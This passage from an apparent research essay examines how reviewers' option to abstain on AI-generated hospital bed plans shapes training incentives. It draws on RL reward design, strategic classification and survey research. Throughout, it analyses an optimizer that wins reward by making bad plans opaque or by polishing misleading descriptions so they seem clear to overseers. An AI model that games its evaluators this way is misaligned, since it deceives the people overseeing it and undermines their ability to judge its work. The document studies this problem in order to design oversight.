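Other experiments on length limits give mixed results. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code and found that dropping more of the cut-off answers made answers grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Dropping 30% of the eligible ones sped up growth about as much as dropping all of them. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that dropping led to longer answers with a limit of 20,000 tokens and shorter ones with a limit of 8,000. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that dropping can steady training,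 but that with a limit of 32,000 tokens, penalizing long answers made answers shorter and more accurate.

Developers have a good reason to drop such answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that penalizing them also penalizes any correct reasoning before the cut. Penalizing plans that reviewers decline to rate would likewise count against the sound parts of a plan they couldn't follow to the end. However, a reviewer's willingness to rate a plan can depend on its wording, while an answer's word count is the same however it reads. These experiments are therefore evidence that dropping unscored outputs can encourage them, but they can't show how much a penalty would encourage a system to polish its wording.

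### Dropping comparisons from the reward model's data

If the ratings train a reward model, a plan dropped for lack of a rating earns whatever reward the model predicts for it. When a contractor could not compare two clips, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of their database. Their reward model still scored every clip the system produced, including clips like those. It had to extrapolate these scores from the clips people had compared, and the predicted score became the abstention payoff.

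A developer who drops cases in this way doesn't choose a and may not know its value. Suppose pages with confident totals earn 0.7 on average from the reviewers who rate them. Many opaque pages also have confident totals, but reviewers abstain on those. A reward model trained only on the ratings may predict about 0.7 for the opaque pages as well, although nobody has judged one to be good. The prediction would be low if opaque pages looked more like the badly rated ones.

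Since only the differences between rewards affect the predicted choices, Christiano and colleagues could rescale the predicted rewards to average zero before training the system on them. On that scale, a zero means that a clip is about average, and the reward model had no separate value for a clip whose quality was unknown.

They also trained several reward predictors and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. A dropped answer doesn't settle the disagreement, so the method would probably keep selecting similar pairs. If it did, contractors would spend more time on clips they couldn't compare, and the problem would show up in a log of abstentions.

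An early benchmark seemed to show that skipping cases helps. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on the preferences of simulated teachers, programs with access to each task's true reward. The perfect teacher compared two clips of a robot's behavior and always preferred the one with the higher reward. Other teachers each had one flaw or habit, such as answering wrongly 10% of the time or giving more weight to the end of a clip. One skipped any pair in which both clips had a true reward below a threshold, and Lee and colleagues discarded those pairs. On Quadruped, a hard task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, systems trained by the skipping teacher did better than those trained by the perfect one, as did systems whose teacher called close pairs equal.

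One possible reason is that a robot can learn little about how to walk from a comparison between two failed attempts. Lee and colleagues describe the skipped pairs in their results as "similar behaviors", although the teacher program skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. The experiment does not test whether systems learn to evade judgment. The teacher decided whether to skip based on the true reward, not on whether anyone could understand the clips, so a robot could not gain by moving in a confusing way. The teacher also marked down a poor clip whenever the other clip was good, whereas a reviewer who cannot follow a bed plan will abstain whatever plan it is paired with.

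More recent work tries to learn from the pairs that earlier methods discarded. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people can mark two clips as too similar to compare. The method represents each clip as a point in an abstract space, then moves the points of such pairs closer together and those of clearly different clips farther apart. It then selects mainly pairs whose points are far apart for people to compare. With simulated teachers who skipped pairs, it had the best average result on all nine robot tasks at the lower of two skip rates, and on eight at the higher one.

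This use of skipped pairs saves people's time, but it could leave more opaque plans unrated. If reviewers often abstain on opaque plans, a method that avoids unclear pairs will show reviewers fewer of those plans. *CLARIFY*'s label is also closer to a tie than to an abstention, since it records that two clips are alike.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as an answer in its own right. The expert can prefer either option, call them equal or call them incomparable. In their model, each option has several values, one for each objective. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between two bed plans in waiting times and in safety, with positive numbers in favour of the first plan. The four answers get these scores:

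- first plan better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second plan better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

α and β set how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly the expert reacts to a conflict between the objectives. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the expert prefers the first plan with a probability of about 73% if it is better by 2 on both objectives. If it is better by 2 on waiting times but worse by 2 on safety, the expert calls the plans incomparable with a probability of about 82%.

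In this model, an answer of "incomparable" indicates that the objectives conflict. With enough varied comparisons, a developer can recover each plan's total value. If there are two objectives, the developer can also recover the separate values, except for their scale and which objective each belongs to. With three or more, many different sets of values fit the same answers. Drago and colleagues point out that people may also call options incomparable because information is missing or the question is ambiguous, but they set those cases aside. If reviewers used the label for plans they could not understand, a developer using this model would infer a conflict between waiting times and safety that might not exist. A hospital using this method would need separate buttons for "I can't weigh these up" and "I can't follow this".

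### Neutral scores and penalties

A fixed neutral score at least makes the reward for an unrated plan known. If that score is 0.5, an opaque description raises the reward of every plan that would otherwise get less than 0.5. When overseers compare plans instead of scoring them, the equivalent is to record "can't tell" as a tie, which pulls the opaque plan's reward towards that of the plan it is compared with. Over many comparisons, the opaque plan would end up near the average, so the result would resemble dropping unrated plans under GRPO.

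In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for answers that a checker failed to confirm. They trained three small language models on mathematics problems without an answer key. A model wrote eight answers to each problem, and software built on Lean, a proof-checking language, tried to verify the most common one. That answer earned the reward if the check succeeded. A failed check is something like an abstention, because either the answer was wrong or the software was unable to state or prove it.

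They tried four treatments of failed checks. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks and the three models.

| Treatment after a failed check | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full reward for the most common answer | 31.0% |
| Reward for a randomly chosen answer | 31.7% |
| Zero for all eight answers | 35.8% |
| Small penalty for the most common answer | 37.1% |

Giving the full reward makes the check irrelevant, because the most common answer earns the same whether or not the check succeeds. Giving all eight answers zero avoids that mistake but leaves nothing to learn from, because no answer scores above or below the group's average. The penalty was 0.01 times the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The other answers gained or lost reward according to how many of them agreed with each other, and a final adjustment made the rewards sum to zero.

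The result is good evidence against giving full reward to unconfirmed answers, but weaker evidence that a penalty works better than zero reward. As Chen and colleagues describe it, giving full reward amounts to majority voting, which they also ran as a separate baseline. The two should have given similar results, but they differed by 7.3 points on one model. The penalty's 1.3-point lead over zero reward could therefore partly be noise, although the penalty did better on all three models.

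Under GRPO, if reviewers abstain on every plan in a group, all the plans earn the same abstention payoff a, so none has an advantage, however low a is. The payoff matters only in groups that mix rated and unrated plans. A system that writes only opaque plans for some task would therefore learn nothing from penalties on that task.

In mixed groups, a penalty can instead reward too much. In the example with four bed plans, a penalty of −1 for the unrated plan gives the plan rated 0.3 an advantage of +0.10, so training makes that plan more likely even though it is the worst of the three that reviewers understood.

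*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with models that can answer "I don't know". Raising the reward for this answer on hard questions also raised the group's average, so the rare correct answers stood out less. Accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, though with only one run per method this could be chance. The researchers solved the problem by calculating all advantages from fixed rewards and then adjusting only those of the abstentions. A developer could similarly calculate the rated plans' advantages only against each other and separately give the unrated plan an advantage of −0.30. The plan rated 0.3 would then keep its negative advantage.

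Penalties also favour simple plans over better but more complicated ones. Suppose a complicated plan scores 0.9 when rated but reviewers abstain on it half the time, while a simple plan scores 0.7 and reviewers abstain on it 10% of the time. If an unrated plan earns a, the complicated plan earns 0.45 + 0.5a on average and the simple one 0.63 + 0.1a, so the complicated plan earns more only if a is above 0.45. But then any bad plan that would score less than 0.45 gains from being opaque. No single value of a can both protect good plans that are hard to follow and discourage the system from making bad plans hard to follow.

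A graded penalty for abstentions reduces the harm to complicated plans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a similar formula for long answers, in which the penalty is zero up to a safe length and then grows with each additional token up to the limit. With ten reviewers per plan, a hospital could ignore the first two abstentions and penalize each one after that. This would protect a sound plan if two reviewers ran out of time, but it would also protect a bad plan that confused only two of them.

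### Blocking and referral

Blocking an unrated plan affects the optimizer only if training takes results into account. If training uses only ratings, the plan's reward still depends on how the hospital records the abstention. Suppose instead that a good plan earns 1 once the hospital has carried it out, a harmful one earns −1 and a blocked one earns 0. Blocking then keeps a harmful plan away from patients, but it also raises the plan's reward from −1 to 0, so training does less to discourage harmful plans that reviewers can't follow.

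The hospital might also send a blocked plan to one reviewer after another until someone rates it. If each reviewer abstains with probability u and the mean rating is m, the expected reward R satisfies:

R = (1 − u) × m + u × R

This gives R = m, so the opaque and clear descriptions of the bad plan both earn 0.2. The optimizer no longer gains from being opaque, but it gains from being clear only if the delay lowers its reward. The reviewer who finally rates an opaque plan may also be the one who read it least carefully.

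Some theoretical work avoids the problem by treating the missing reward as hidden. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor who gives rewards may leave. The system then sees no rewards, but its goal still includes those the supervisor would have given. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes tasks in which the system can turn monitoring on but incurs a penalty for doing so. In such models, an unrated plan still earns its own value, so the system gains nothing by going unobserved. In ordinary training, a reward that nobody gave does not exist, so someone has to decide what an unrated plan earns.

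Passing unrated plans to a better-informed judge makes the payoff a differ from plan to plan, so it can protect good plans without also protecting bad ones. If the panel gives the bad plan 0.2, then a = 0.2 for that plan, and the opaque description earns no more than the clear one. If the panel gives the complicated plan 0.9, then a = 0.9, and the plan earns 0.90 in total, against 0.70 for the simple one.

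Discarded cases can be worth judging again. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models improved when the developers relabelled comparisons they had earlier discarded. However, automatic filters had discarded those comparisons, not raters who abstained, and the developers call the finding "purely empirical". Discarded cases can also be numerous. For the *Omni-Reward* (2025) dataset, the developers removed 15% of the samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better.

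The hospital's panel needs a week per plan, so it may be able to examine only one unrated plan in ten. If training drops the other nine and the rated plans average 0.6, the bad plan's payoff is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, which preserves most of the benefit of being opaque. The hospital could restore the incentive by counting each examined plan ten times, though this would make training noisier. Survey researchers use a similar correction when they follow up a sample of people who did not respond.

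Reviewers seldom abstain on the polished description, so it is rarely referred to the panel. It earns 0.74 when a = 0.2, against 0.20 for the clear description. The panel would therefore have to examine some rated plans as well. If it replaced the rating of any misleadingly described plan it examined with −1, it would have to examine more than a third of rated plans for the polished description to earn less than the clear one. With a penalty of −5, examining slightly more than one in ten would be enough. But a penalty that large would also fall on honest descriptions whenever the panel mistook an ordinary disagreement with the reviewers for deception.

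## Does the option to abstain deter manipulation or invite more of it?

Chow's rule assumes that cases stay the same whatever rule the evaluator adopts. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, drops this assumption and studies people who present themselves differently to get a better verdict. It usually considers applicants for loans or school places, so its results apply to overseers of AI only by analogy, but it gives a precise way to ask what an optimizer would do if reviewers could decline to rate its plans.

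### Judging people who know the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who heard about it could buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues turn the problem into a game with two players:

1. The Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts some applicants and rejects the rest.
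2. The Contestant sees the classifier and may change an applicant's features, such as the number of books, at a cost.

The Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the Contestant's original features. The Contestant wants to be accepted, but weighs this against the effort or expense of changing its features. Since the Jury moves first, it can choose a classifier by working out how the Contestant would respond to each one. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A classifier designed to account for gaming beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of how hard gaming was.

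*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example of how the Jury can respond. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the bar is 50, applicants with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to reach it, and the Jury will wrongly accept them. If the bar is 52, an applicant with 49 gains nothing by reaching it, because the three extra points cost as much as acceptance is worth. Applicants with 50 or 51 still gain by raising their scores to 52, so every verdict is right.

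The qualified applicants with 50 or 51 now have to bear the cost of gaining points that give the Jury no information about their ability. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted the "social burden". They prove, for a broad class of costs, that this burden rises whenever an institution replaces the rule that is best when nobody adapts with one that is more accurate when people do.

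In the hospital, the reviewers are the Jury and the optimizer is the Contestant. The features are whatever the one-page description shows, and the original features are those of the eighty-page plan.

### Adding the option to abstain

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) add abstention to this game in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, and believe they are the first to do so. A decision maker announces a classifier, which marks cases good or bad, and a rule for when to abstain. The people being judged, called agents, then choose how to appear. An agent gains 1 from a good verdict and nothing from a bad verdict or an abstention, and loses more the further their appearance is from the truth. The decision maker loses 1 for each wrong verdict and c for each abstention. The classifier is fixed and may not be the best available, so the decision maker chooses only when to abstain.

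Their first result is that the best abstention rule never raises the decision maker's loss. The decision maker can always choose never to abstain, and agents then respond exactly as they would if the option did not exist, so the best rule does at least as well as having no option. This holds for any c and any mix of agents, but it does not protect against a badly chosen rule.

The second result is that a decision maker who expects manipulation should not abstain less than one who doesn't. More exactly, the best rule under manipulation can't rate every case that would be worth rating without it and also rate additional cases. The proof assumes an informative classifier, roughly one whose "good" cases are more likely to be good than its "bad" ones. The result holds because any appearance that earns a good verdict gives unqualified agents something to copy. A case that was too doubtful to rate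 when everyone was honest only becomes more doubtful once others can profit by imitating it.

Abstaining on cases that look bad, by contrast, has no effect on manipulation. Alkarmi and colleagues show that the decision maker can treat these cases as if every agent were honest, because no agent would make an effort to look like a case that gets a bad verdict. If the hospital's reviewers mostly abstained on plans that already looked poor, the optimizer would have no more reason to write honest descriptions than before.

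### Two worked cases

In an example from Alkarmi and colleagues, each agent's true quality is equally likely to be any number between −2 and 2, and agents above 0 are qualified. The classifier marks an agent good if their apparent quality is 0 or above, but the decision maker abstains if it is within T of 0. An agent therefore needs an apparent quality of T or above to get a good verdict.

Faking a distance d lowers a person's payoff by d²/K², so K is the furthest distance worth faking, and a larger K makes faking easier. Let c be 0.3. If nobody faked, the classifier would be right about everyone, so the decision maker would have no reason to abstain.

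Suppose first that K = 1. Without abstention, unqualified agents between −1 and 0 all move up to 0 and get a good verdict. They make up a quarter of all agents, so the loss is 0.25. With abstention, the best T is 1. Even an agent just below 0 would then have to fake a distance of slightly more than 1, which isn't worth it, so no unqualified agent fakes. The decision maker abstains on the quarter of agents between −1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

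However, qualified agents between 0 and 1 would also go unrated if they were honest, so they now exaggerate and move up to 1. They fake as much in total as the unqualified agents did before. The average qualified agent now loses a sixth of the value of a good verdict to faking, whereas before they lost nothing.

Now suppose K = 3. Without abstention, every unqualified agent can reach 0, so half of all verdicts are wrong. With abstention, the best T is 2, the top of the scale. Agents above −1 can still reach it, so the share of agents who are unqualified and fake falls from half to a quarter. The decision maker wrongly rates that quarter good and abstains on another quarter, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. But the unqualified agents who still fake must move between 2 and 3 units, compared with at most 2 without abstention.

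| | K = 1, no abstention | K = 1, abstention | K = 3, no abstention | K = 3, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| Unqualified agents who fake | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Average distance faked by the unqualified | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Qualified agents who exaggerate | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Average distance faked by the qualified | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |

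The percentages and averages are over all agents. With K = 3, abstention more than doubles the total amount of faking, from 0.5 to 1.125, even though it lowers the loss. So abstention can deter some manipulators and make the rest manipulate more.

When the loss from abstaining is less than half the loss from an error (c < 0.5), abstention reduces average faking by the unqualified if K is below about 2.8 and increases it if K is higher. If K is more than 4, every agent can reach any point on the scale, and the loss is 0.5 whatever T the decision maker chooses. When c is above 0.5, the best band is narrower and deters less, so with K = 1 the unqualified still fake three quarters as much as they would without abstention.

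In simulations where chance partly determined who was qualified, Alkarmi and colleagues found that the best T was consistently higher when agents could fake. Abstention reduced the harm from faking most when faking was neither very easy nor too difficult to be worthwhile.

If this carries over to the hospital, a low abstention rate among good plans would not mean that their descriptions were honest. If a modest description left reviewers unsure about a good plan, the plan would need a more confident description to get a verdict. Reviewers would then see similar descriptions for good plans and for weak plans that the optimizer had managed to make look good.

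### The higher bar does the deterring

In this example, abstention stops unqualified agents from faking by making a good verdict harder to reach. The decision maker could also do this by moving the classifier's line, as in Braverman and Garg's example. With K = 1, moving the line from 0 to 1 would lead to the same faking as the abstention band. The agents between −1 and 0 would then get the bad verdict they deserve instead of an abstention, so the loss would be 0.

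An abstention rule can do just as well if it covers only agents who appear to be between 0 and 1. All the agents in that range would move up to 1, so the decision maker would never have to abstain. The loss of 0.075 in the example comes from using a band of equal width on both sides of 0. That band also excludes agents just below 0 from rating, even though the classifier was already right about them.

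With K = 3, the decision maker could do even better by declining to rate anyone who appears good, because nobody would then have a reason to fake. The unqualified half of agents would correctly be rated bad, and abstaining on the other half would produce a loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, less than half the earlier 0.325. The same rule would work if faking were free. At the hospital, reviewers could reject plans based on the page but would send every promising one to the panel. That makes sense if a page can make almost any plan look good, but the panel needs a week for each plan and would soon become the bottleneck.

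Raising the standard for a good plan requires the decision maker to know what the current standard is. A hospital may find it hard to adjust a human reviewer's idea of a good plan, but it can easily tell reviewers to answer "cannot judge" more often. Real plans can also be hard to judge even when nobody manipulates them, and marking all of those bad would produce errors that abstention avoids.

### What the result depends on

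In Alkarmi and colleagues' model, an unrated agent earns nothing. If it instead earns half as much as an agent with a good verdict, with K = 1 and c = 0.3 unchanged, unqualified agents who would otherwise get a bad verdict have a reason to fake their way into the abstention band. The best T is then about 0.71, with a loss of 0.106. About 18% of all agents fake to go unrated, which none did before. The option still helps the decision maker, but it also invites a new kind of manipulation, in which agents make weak plans harder to judge.

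The decision maker must also choose the rule well. Suppose they believe that K is 2 and set T at 2, but K is really 0.5. They then abstain on all agents from −2 to 1.5, and the loss is about 0.26, compared with 0.125 without abstention. For large problems, finding the best rule may be infeasible even with perfect information. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding a global optimum in strategic classification as computationally intractable, although Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for some cost functions. Reviewers who abstain when a page makes them uneasy aren't calculating a best rule.

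The decision maker also commits to the rule in advance, and may later want to break it. With K = 3 and T = 2, three quarters of all agents appear to be at exactly 2, and a third of those are unqualified. A good verdict at 2 therefore has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, which exceeds c, so under Chow's rule the decision maker should abstain on all of these agents. But if agents expected this, they would stop faking, and anyone who appeared to be at 2 would really be there and worth rating. Braverman and Garg find a similar problem with rules that accept people at random with set probabilities. These rules can discourage all manipulation, but once nobody manipulates, the Jury does better to return to a rule without randomness.

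Agents must also know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this a key assumption throughout the field and studies agents who instead estimate the rule from examples. An optimizer similarly learns how reviewers behave only from their ratings. It may not respond to the abstention rule early in training, but after many rounds it may respond to reviewers' actual habits, including ones the hospital never intended.

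The last assumption matters most for legibility. Agents in this model can change only their appearance, so every change is a kind of faking. An optimizer could also make the plan itself easier to follow, but the model cannot represent that.

### When a rule produces real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies agents who can either improve themselves or game the test. An evaluator scores each agent using only the features it can see, such as marks. Each agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage.

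The main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying the homework raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counted, the student would do best to cheat. But raising both marks by 2 without studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 20 minutes longer than studying. A teacher who weights the two marks suitably can therefore get the student to spend all their time studying.

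If cheating and copying each added 5 per hour, the same replacement would take only 48 minutes. The student could then match any amount of studying and have time left over to raise the marks further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get this student to study. In general, the teacher can induce the student to do nothing but study exactly when:

(study's gain on the test / cheating's gain) + (study's gain on homework / copying's gain) ≥ 1

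The sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33, in the first case and 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this test for any number of activities and features. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher features can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum with suitable weights can too. If marks rise in proportion to effort in the first case, each mark must count for between a third and two thirds of the grade. Outside that range, the student does better by gaming whichever mark counts for more.

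The hospital could apply the same reasoning by having reviewers judge both how well the page reads and whether they can use it to answer a set question, such as how many nurses the recovery unit has on Saturdays. Simplifying the plan would help with both. Polishing the wording would help only with how the page reads, and writing a stock answer would help only with the question. Simplifying the plan could therefore be the quickest way to do well on both, even if polishing were the quickest way to make the page read well.

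This suggests that the effect of abstention depends on why reviewers abstain. If they abstain when a page reads badly, the option makes polishing more advantageous. If they abstain when they can't answer the set question, it rewards pages that let them answer it, which polishing doesn't affect. So a hospital might gain more from telling its reviewers when to abstain than from just allowing them to. Nobody appears to have tested this with overseers of AI.

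The analogy is imperfect because Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always want a higher score, whereas an optimizer that only needs to stop reviewers from abstaining may do no more than it takes to get a verdict. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to this situation. Its agents want to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect the features.

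### Choosing how complex to be

Economists have studied a closely related situation, in which someone seeking approval for a proposal chooses how hard it is to understand. In Perez-Richet and Prady's *Complicating to Persuade?* (2012), a sender with a good or bad product writes a report and chooses its complexity. A receiver sees how complex the report is, decides how much effort to spend understanding it, and then approves or rejects the product. A sender with a bad product can easily copy the complexity of a good product's report, so both kinds of report end up equally complex.

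The sender simplifies the report if the receiver starts out inclined to reject, and may make it more complex than necessary if the receiver starts out inclined to approve. A receiver who understands less relies more on their initial inclination, which helps the sender only if that inclination is favourable. In this model, more complexity always leaves the receiver worse off.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023), a designer chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product. Complexity makes the evaluator's information noisier. The designer wants approval but gains more from an approved bad product than from a good one, perhaps because good products cost more to make.

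A numerical example shows how the reviewer's starting belief matters. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Reading a simple plan gives the wrong impression 10% of the time, and reading a complex one 40% of the time. One reviewer starts out thinking that 30% of plans are good, and another that 70% are. For simplicity, neither treats a plan's complexity as evidence of its quality.

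| Chance of approval | Good plan, simple | Good plan, complex | Bad plan, simple | Bad plan, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reviewer (30%) | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Trusting reviewer (70%) | 90% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Even after a favourable impression of a complex plan, the sceptical reviewer thinks it is only about 39% likely to be good and rejects it. Even after an unfavourable impression, the trusting reviewer thinks it is about 61% likely to be good and approves it. Good and bad plans are therefore both more likely to be approved if they are simple when the reviewer is sceptical and complex when the reviewer is trusting. Simplicity helps a bad plan with the sceptical reviewer, who sometimes mistakes a simple bad plan for a good one but never approves a plan they can't follow.

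In the full model, evaluators also learn from complexity, and their beliefs match what designers do. Asriyan and colleagues find that designers simplify everything when evaluators are very sceptical and complicate everything when they are very trusting. For some beliefs in between, designers simplify good products and complicate bad ones. When evaluators have a better alternative to the proposed product, they become pickier, and products get better and simpler. If designers' interests become close enough to evaluators', products get better but also more complex, because evaluators trust designers more. A hospital that came to trust its AI system might similarly receive better plans that were harder to check.

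The evaluators in these models can only approve or reject, so the models apply to abstention only indirectly. A reviewer who must give a verdict and tends to approve plans they can't follow is like the trusting reviewer. If the same reviewer can abstain and unrated plans earn little, the optimizer faces something closer to the sceptical reviewer, so the option to abstain would favour simpler plans, even among bad ones. If unrated plans earn an average reward or go ahead by default, a confused reviewer still acts like a trusting one, and the option does little to discourage complexity.

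However, neither model accounts for polished descriptions. Both assume that evaluators know how complex a proposal is, and therefore how far to trust their impression of it. Asriyan and colleagues' evaluator may not know why a product is complex, but still sees how noisy the information is. A description that makes a confusing plan feel clear breaks this assumption. The sceptical reviewer would treat an impression with a 40% chance of error as if the chance were 10%, and would approve the plan whenever the description made a good impression.

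### Real clarity against apparent clarity

The models suggest a comparison between the ways an optimizer could respond when reviewers abstain on one of its plans. It could leave the plan opaque, make it really clear, or make it only apparently clear. Let q be the share of reviewers who then give a verdict, m their average rating, a the abstention payoff and k the cost of the change. The optimizer's net reward is:

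q × m + (1 − q) × a − k

Real clarity earns more than apparent clarity when:

k(real) − k(apparent) < q(real) × (m(real) − a) − q(apparent) × (m(apparent) − a)

If reviewers are equally willing to rate both versions, a cancels out and the condition becomes:

k(real) − k(apparent) < q × (m(real) − m(apparent))

The optimizer then chooses between the two kinds of clarity based only on how much effort each takes and how reviewers rate the results. If a good plan would get the same rating either way, the optimizer makes it genuinely clear only if that takes less effort than polishing it. For the earlier bad plan with three possible descriptions, the extra effort of polishing would have to exceed 0.54 before the optimizer chose genuine clarity.

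An invented example shows how these penalties interact with the abstention payoff. Suppose all reviewers abstain on the opaque version of a good plan. With either kind of clarity, 90% of them rate it, giving it 0.8 on average. Real clarity carries a penalty of 0.3.

| | Opaque | Really clear | Apparently clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing costs 0.1, a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | **0.67** |
| Polishing costs 0.1, a = 0 | 0 | 0.42 | **0.62** |
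| Polishing costs 0.4, a = 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Polishing costs 0.4, a = 0 | 0 | **0.42** | 0.32 |

The highest reward in each row is in bold. The optimizer polishes at either abstention payoff if polishing takes little effort. When polishing takes a lot of effort, lowering the payoff from 0.5 to 0 changes the best choice from an opaque plan to a clear one, and this is the only case in which abstention makes the plan more legible.

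A parent pays for books with money, whereas a change made in training gives up reward elsewhere and may be hard for the training process to discover and repeat. Making a bed plan clearer may mean using the beds less well, but polishing its presentation leaves the plan unchanged. This gives some reason to expect polishing to be the easier change in many cases, though that is a guess about training that can't be confirmed from these models. As a system gets better at writing, both kinds of clarity could become easier to produce, and the theory doesn't show which would do so faster.

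The hospital could make plans easier to check and shortages harder to hide by requiring every description to include a table of nurses by ward and day. The table would add only a few lines to the description of a plan with enough nurses. If a plan had too few, the optimizer would have to print either the shortage or a false number, which a reviewer could catch by opening the full plan at page 50.

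## What do people do when they are allowed to answer "don't know"?

In the theory of strategic classification, an evaluator abstains according to a rule, but a hospital reviewer may also abstain because they are confused, tired or bored, and the optimizer adapts to all of these reasons. Survey researchers have argued about such reasons since the 1960s, because they have to decide whether to print "don't know" on their questionnaires. Most of their questions are about opinions, which have no right answer, whereas a bed plan can be bad whatever the reviewer thinks. Their results therefore apply to overseers of AI only by analogy, although there are a few recent studies of people who rate AI output.

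### Two explanations

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on some issues, people's answers to a question had little to do with their answers to the same question in an earlier interview. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had picked an answer anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In Converse's simplest model, people either have a fixed opinion or answer at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion and there are two possible answers, the share who answer the same way twice is:

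s + (1 − s)/2

If 70% of people repeat their answer, only 40% have an opinion, because half of the other 60% repeat theirs by luck.

A "don't know" option should improve a survey, since people without an opinion no longer have to guess. Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) compared different versions of the same questions and found many "floaters", people who say "don't know" if the questionnaire offers it and otherwise give an opinion.

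The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a different explanation in 1991. To answer a question properly, people have to understand it, recall what they know, form a judgment from it and match that judgment to one of the answers. Many skip part of this work and give a merely acceptable answer, which Krosnick called satisficing. They are more likely to do this when the question is hard, they find such thinking difficult, or they don't much care. "Don't know" is an easy answer for them, even if a little thought would have produced a real opinion.

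The two explanations imply different results if the option is removed. Suppose 40 of 100 reviewers press "cannot judge" on a bed plan. Removing the button would add 40 random guesses to the data if those reviewers have no basis for a verdict, but up to 40 informed verdicts if they were saving themselves effort.

### The case for satisficing

Krosnick and colleagues tested these predictions in nine experiments across three household surveys, reported in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). Some respondents were offered a "no opinion" option and others were not. People chose it more often if they had less education, put little effort into answering, answered secretly rather than aloud, or were asked the question late in the survey.

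Two of these patterns could have explanations other than satisficing. Less educated people may find the questions harder to think about, but they may also have fewer opinions on public affairs. People who answer in secret may feel less pressure to make an effort, or they may find it less embarrassing to admit they don't know. The other two are stronger evidence of satisficing. People don't come to know less as an interview goes on, so unless the later questions were more obscure, the increase in "don't know" answers suggests that people were getting tired.

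Krosnick and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers by checking whether people answered consistently over time and whether their answers changed when the researchers altered something in the question that ought to matter. If the "don't know" option had been removing random answers, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent and less responsive to those changes. It did neither, and many survey organizations now leave the option out.

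This is reasonable evidence that a "don't know" option loses some real opinions, but a modest amount of guessing is hard to detect this way. Suppose 85% of people who would answer even if offered the option give the same answer when asked again. If leaving out the option adds guessers who make up 15% of the sample, the overall figure falls only to about 80%, and a study would need several hundred people in each group to have much chance of detecting the drop.

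### A reassessment online

The interviews behind the 2002 results took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. For *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (*Political Science Research and Methods*, 2024), Elkjær and Wlezien ran a new online experiment with 4,810 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses and asked whether people supported or opposed eight policies, including the estate tax, the minimum wage and vaccine mandates. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw "don't know" below the other answers. The consent form told all respondents that they could skip questions.

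People who were offered a "don't know" option chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The rate was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% for the other issues. Respondents who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics chose "don't know" about twice as often as those who could answer four or five.

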